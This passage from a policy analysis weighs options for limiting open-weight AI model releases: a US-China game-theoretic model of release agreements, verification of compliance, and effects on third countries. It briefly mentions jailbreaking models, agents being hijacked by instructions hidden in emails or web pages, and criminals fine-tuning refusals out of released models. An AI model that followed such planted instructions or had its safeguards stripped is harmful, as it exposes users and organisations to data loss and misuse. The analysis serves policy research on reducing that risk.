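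Other campaigners for American open models have different aims. The ATOM Project argues for such models on the grounds of research, market share and a secure American supply of AI. A programme could achieve all of these aims and still leave criminals with the same models as before.

Buying a safer model partly protects the buyer. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) and to hijack. A hijacked AI agent follows instructions that someone hid in an email or web page it read. An American company that switched to a more resistant model would reduce its own risk of losing data this way. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

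A criminal can fine-tune the refusals out of Beam or download a Chinese model instead. Reflection's standard for release was that Beam should add no risk beyond what already existed. On a test of practical molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5% and Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, while 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Publishing Beam therefore seems to have added little danger in this area, though it did not reduce the danger that already existed.

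Public money for safer models does little against criminals, because someone attacking a hospital can still choose a dangerous model. The money mostly changes who supplies honest users. Vaccines are different because each dose protects someone even if a worse vaccine is on the market.

The government could reduce the danger more widely by paying for methods that other developers copy. Hedlin compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. A cheap filter or a safeguard that survives fine-tuning would be useful to Chinese developers too, and they might adopt it if it didn't make their models worse. The government could make such methods a condition of payment and require winners to publish them.

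Badly designed payments could do harm. If the government rewarded performance above all, the winner might publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell American open developers the right to distil their models, which would help the open developers catch up faster. If that cut open models' lag behind closed ones from six months to four, and defenders closed half of the remaining openings every six months, the share still open when criminals got the model would rise from 50% to 63%.

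### The options beside a release limit

The table compares these measures with a three-month hold on the weights that leaves the API open. The cost figures use the same assumptions as before: revenue halves every four months, and 30% of it depends on the download.

| Measure | Danger reduced | Cost to developers | Dependence on foreign cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Some for biology, if the removed text is hard to replace; little for hacking | Under 1% of training compute, and a weaker model in nearby subjects | High: an unfiltered foreign model offers the same knowledge |
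| Duties on hosts | Moderate for the largest models; none on private machines | Small, since hosts pay | Moderate: criminals can use hosts abroad |
| Early access for defenders | Large where repairs are quick; little for biology | A little over 2% of revenue for two weeks | Low, if defenders use domestic closed models |
| Safe harbour from lawsuits | Small and unmeasured | Testing costs, offset by fewer legal risks | High: foreign developers have little to gain from it |
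| Manhattan Institute's trade | Uncertain: better cooperation, but more strong open models | Up to 13% of a model's revenue, if published after a year | Low for sharing information; high for limiting what criminals can download |
| Public money | Little against criminals; some for companies that switch | None: developers gain | Low for changing supplier; high for reducing misuse |
| Three-month release limit | Up to three more months for repairs | About 12% of revenue | High: ends when an equal foreign model appears |

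The right choice depends on the model. For the hypothetical start-up with a 30-billion-parameter hacking model, filtering would remove the ability the start-up sells, and duties on hosts would not cover anyone who ran the model on a laptop. Giving defenders early access through the API would work much better. Holding back the weights for two weeks to do this would cost the start-up about $1.4 million, compared with $7.0 million for three months.

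If officials wanted the full three months, they could pay the start-up the $7.0 million to wait. Defenders would get as much time as they would under a legal limit, and the government wouldn't need an order against publication, which a court might strike down. Other developers might then exaggerate how dangerous their models were to get paid, so the government would have to test each model before offering money.

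## Allowing for what the other country does

Any limit a government chooses protects people only until a developer outside its reach publishes an equally capable model. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, so anyone who wanted that ability had a substitute within a day. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai didn't publish a model that could build complete attacks until August.

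### What a limit achieves alone

Suppose one country delays the release of a model's weights by *d* months, and a developer in the other country publishes an equal model *g* months after the first model's planned release date. Defenders then gain *d* or *g* months, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that the delay is three months and that defenders close half of the remaining openings every six months.

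| When the other country publishes an equal model (*g*) | Extra time for defenders | Share of remaining openings they close in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Already published | None | 0% |
| After half a month | Half a month | 6% |
| After 1 month | 1 month | 11% |
| After 3 months or more | 3 months | 29% |

An American limit would currently tend to fall in the top row. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, so if the government held back an American one such as Reflection's Beam, criminals could download a stronger Chinese one. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who for this reason doubts that restricting American developers would keep such abilities from malicious people elsewhere. His objection is weaker if the American model is as good as the best closed ones. Open models have trailed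 the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking, so all three months of a limit would probably help.

At present, a Chinese limit on open-weight releases would achieve more than an American one, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. It would work until an American developer released the weights of an equally capable model. American hospitals and banks may therefore benefit more from a Chinese limit, which gives the US government a reason to negotiate.

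### The choice as a game

Suppose each government decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to limit the release of its strongest open models. If both do, each gains safety worth *S*. If only one does, it loses market share worth *M* to the other country. If neither does, nothing changes.

| | China limits | China leaves release free |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | Each gets *S* | United States gets −*M*, China gets *M* |
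| **United States leaves release free** | United States gets *M*, China gets −*M* | Each gets 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither government can do better by changing only its own decision. When both limit, a government that breaks away gets *M* instead of *S*, so mutual limits are stable if *S* is at least *M*. If *S* is 3, for example, they are stable when *M* is 2 but not when *M* is 4, because breaking away would then raise a government's result from 3 to 4.

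Free publication in both countries is stable in both cases, because a government that starts limiting it alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −*M*. The two governments can therefore stay at 0 even when both would prefer the 3 they could get by limiting together.

How sure does a government have to be of the other before it limits? If it thinks the other will limit with probability *p*, limiting is worth *pS* − (1 − *p*)*M* on average, and leaving release free is worth *pM*. Limiting is at least as good when

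*p* ≥ *M*/*S*.

With *S* = 3 and *M* = 2, the government has to be at least 67% confident. A rival's promise may not give it that much confidence, even though the rival would have no reason to break the promise.

Repetition can help when *M* is larger than *S*, since governments face the choice again with each generation of models. Suppose each limits until it discovers that the other has cheated, and never limits again after that. Suppose also that a government values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before. Keeping the agreement is worth *S*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is worth *M* for each of the *k* rounds before the other side notices, and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if

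*δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − *S*/*M*.

With *S* = 3 and *M* = 4, *δ* must be at least 0.25 if the other side notices within one round, and at least 0.71 if it takes four rounds. Quick detection can therefore preserve an agreement between governments that care little about the future.

The basic game also assumes that a limit in one country achieves nothing. If the limit instead provides some safety *s* before the other country catches up, both countries benefit, since criminals attack in both. The government that limits gets *s* − *M*, so acting alone is worthwhile if *s* is larger than *M*. But the other government gets *s* + *M* for staying out. With *S* = 3 and *M* = 2, mutual limits hold if *s* is 0.5 and fail if it is 1.5. A longer lead raises *s*, which makes acting alone more useful but an agreement harder to keep.

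### Unequal stakes, and players the game omits

*M* is probably larger for China than for the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights compensate for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for. If *S* is 3 for both countries, but *M* is 2 for the United States and 4 for China, China would break the agreement unless it received something worth at least 1 for keeping it.

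More American chips would be an obvious concession to offer China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September. But better chips would help Chinese developers train stronger models, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November.

Criminals don't take part in the game, but much of *S* depends on them. They keep every model that is already public, so an agreement protects people only from what newer models add. They could also get an equal model from a third country. The French developer Mistral, for instance, would not be bound by an agreement between Washington and Beijing. If a developer elsewhere publishes an equal model straight away with probability *q*, expected safety falls to (1 − *q*)*S*. With *S* = 3 and *M* = 2, mutual limits fail once *q* exceeds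 one third.

Companies influence how each government estimates *S* and *M*. A developer knows roughly what a delay would cost it and tells officials, as Chinese companies did in July and American companies did in their open letter that month. The people a limit would protect are scattered, and most don't know it would protect them. A government may therefore act as if *M* were 4 when the country's real loss is 2. Closed developers push governments in the opposite direction. They gain customers when open models arrive late, so they have a reason to exaggerate *S*.

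The two countries' gains and losses in this market also don't simply offset each other. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they used. If those models disappeared, China would lose some influence but no revenue from these two companies, and the companies might have to pay more for American replacements.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not announced any limit on open weights.

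At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That phrase is broader and doesn't commit China to the purpose Bessent described.

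Bessent told Axios on 16 September that he expected his talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to cover "both open and closed weight models". China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI. Neither side has published what was said about open weights.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping the technology under human control. The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions open weights or non-state actors.

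*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

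In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing release limits, but exchanging test methods wouldn't oblige anyone to withhold a model that failed.

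Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions open weights. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

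### Proposals for a shared threshold and shared tests

Most published proposals start with dangers that both governments fear. Before the May summit, Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggested seeking common ground on preventing AI from helping people acquire biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It advised the leaders to build a shared understanding before making specific commitments.

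Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, the first was small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Neither proposal, as Roytburg describes it, includes a limit on open weights, but such a limit would need verification, so it could fit into Amodei's second step.

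Unlike most arms control, an agreement to limit releases would let each government keep using its own strongest models, since it would restrict only who else gets the weights. It therefore suits the two countries' shared aim of keeping capabilities from criminals, without requiring either to fall behind the other.

The two governments could start with the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which appears in both China's draft export rules and the abandoned American Diffusion Rule. They could agree on it quickly, but it would achieve little because probably no published Chinese model has reached it. A threshold based on a test would be more useful. For example, both countries could delay the release of any model for three months if, after fine-tuning, it can break into a defended test network without human help.

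Cheung and Wang's account of Chinese policy suggests that Beijing might accept something like this. They describe a move towards three tiers, in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The draft rules published in October, two months after their article, are milder, but the middle tier is close to what a shared test would require. The United States would have to change more, because it exempts American open models from its voluntary tests.

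Countries could also start testing models together before they agree on a threshold. The British and American governments had to test the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot hosted. If China exempted government testers from the ordinary licence that its draft rules require for sending unpublished weights abroad, they could also test how a model behaves after retraining. Moonshot might prefer to let the testers work on its own computers rather than trust a foreign government with its most valuable file.

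### Why sceptics doubt that an agreement would work

American sceptics don't trust China to keep its side of a deal, and some fear that talks could backfire. Semafor found that the disagreement doesn't follow party lines and that even supporters of a dialogue are wary. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details.

Some of the distrust is about motives. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, which implies that China might lose interest once it caught up. Chinese officials are similarly suspicious of American companies. Axios reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Even if both suspicions are correct, they don't rule out a narrow agreement. In the game, a government's motives matter only through *S* and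 *M*, and each government presumably wants to protect its own hospitals.

A more serious objection is that officials may see the technology mainly as a race. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead helps defenders find flaws early, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using a Chinese model against someone who hasn't fixed them. If American officials believe a lead is enough, they will set *S* close to zero, and no agreement would be worth the lost market.

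Researchers also question whether testing a model's weights measures the right thing. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it use files and run programs on its own. A model might fail to break into a network with one set of tools but succeed with better ones published a month later. A shared test would have to specify the tools and allow for improvements, and each country would want the choices that suited its own developers.

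### Checking that the other side keeps its promise

Publishing weights is a public act, so each government could see a breach of a release limit within hours, which keeps *k* low in the repeated game. An agreement not to train a powerful model would be much harder to check, because training happens inside private data centres and inspectors would need access to the buildings or the chips.

Foreign testers can also download a published model and check whether its developer described it honestly. If Z.ai said a model was below the threshold and American officials found that it could break into a defended network, they would have strong evidence of a violation. That evidence would come too late to recall the model, but it could affect what both sides did next. The officials would also have to show that the model had this ability at release, and that nobody had since discovered a new way to bring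 it out.

Leaks like those of Meta's first Llama and the unreleased Mistral model make it harder to decide who is responsible. If an unreleased Qwen model appeared on an anonymous account, Alibaba could deny publishing it, truthfully or not. Investigators could compare the model's weights with those of Alibaba's earlier models, or its answers with those from Alibaba's API. This might prove whose model it was, but not who uploaded it.

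A developer would gain less from a fake leak than from an open breach, because an anonymous upload brings in few customers, no licence fees and no reputation. The commercial temptation, *M*, is therefore mostly to cheat in public, where the other side would notice. A state that only wanted to lower its rival's prices could still benefit from a fake leak, and criminals could use the model no matter who uploaded it.

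An agreement could make each government responsible for the security of its developers' weights. A developer would have to report a leak within a day through the new incident channel and let its own government investigate. A single leak, promptly reported, would not count as a breach of the agreement, but a series of leaks that served the same country's interests would. The governments haven't said whether the channel covers leaked weights.

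### Countries that build on other people's models

Many governments use open models because they want AI that a foreign company can't switch off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 were built from scratch, and four did both, so 23 relied at least partly on open weights. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would affect projects such as Singapore's model for Southeast Asian languages, which is built on Qwen.

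*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the consequences for such countries. It describes China's draft export controls as a sign that the country's long support for open-weight models may be shifting (CNAS, 2026). The draft still allows open-weight releases under an automatic licence, but Beijing could withdraw that licence later, and a government planning a national model for the next decade has to allow for that.

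Open weights don't make a country fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically exchange one dependency for another. Lawfare compares the models to the subsidised telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries, and notes that Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits the chips and cloud services used with a model better than it fits the weights, which keep working whatever the supplier does.

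Third countries also have political reasons to resist a limit. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council against letting safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If China agreed with the United States to withhold models, it would disappoint the countries it has invited to share them. This adds to China's *M*, though it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

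How much these countries would lose depends on the kind of limit. With a three-month delay, Singapore could keep working with the previous Qwen until the new one was released. A permanent ceiling on what developers may publish would leave Singapore's model further behind every year and give the country a strong reason to pay for a model from Mistral or train its own.

Defenders in other countries matter as well. If only Americans and Chinese get early access during a delay, a hospital in Nairobi has to wait for the public release, and attackers get the model on the same day. The hospital would benefit from repairs made during the delay to software it shares with American hospitals, but programs used only in Kenya would remain unrepaired. Offering early access to defenders elsewhere would be a small burden on the two governments, and without it, other countries would have less reason to stop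 their own developers from publishing first.
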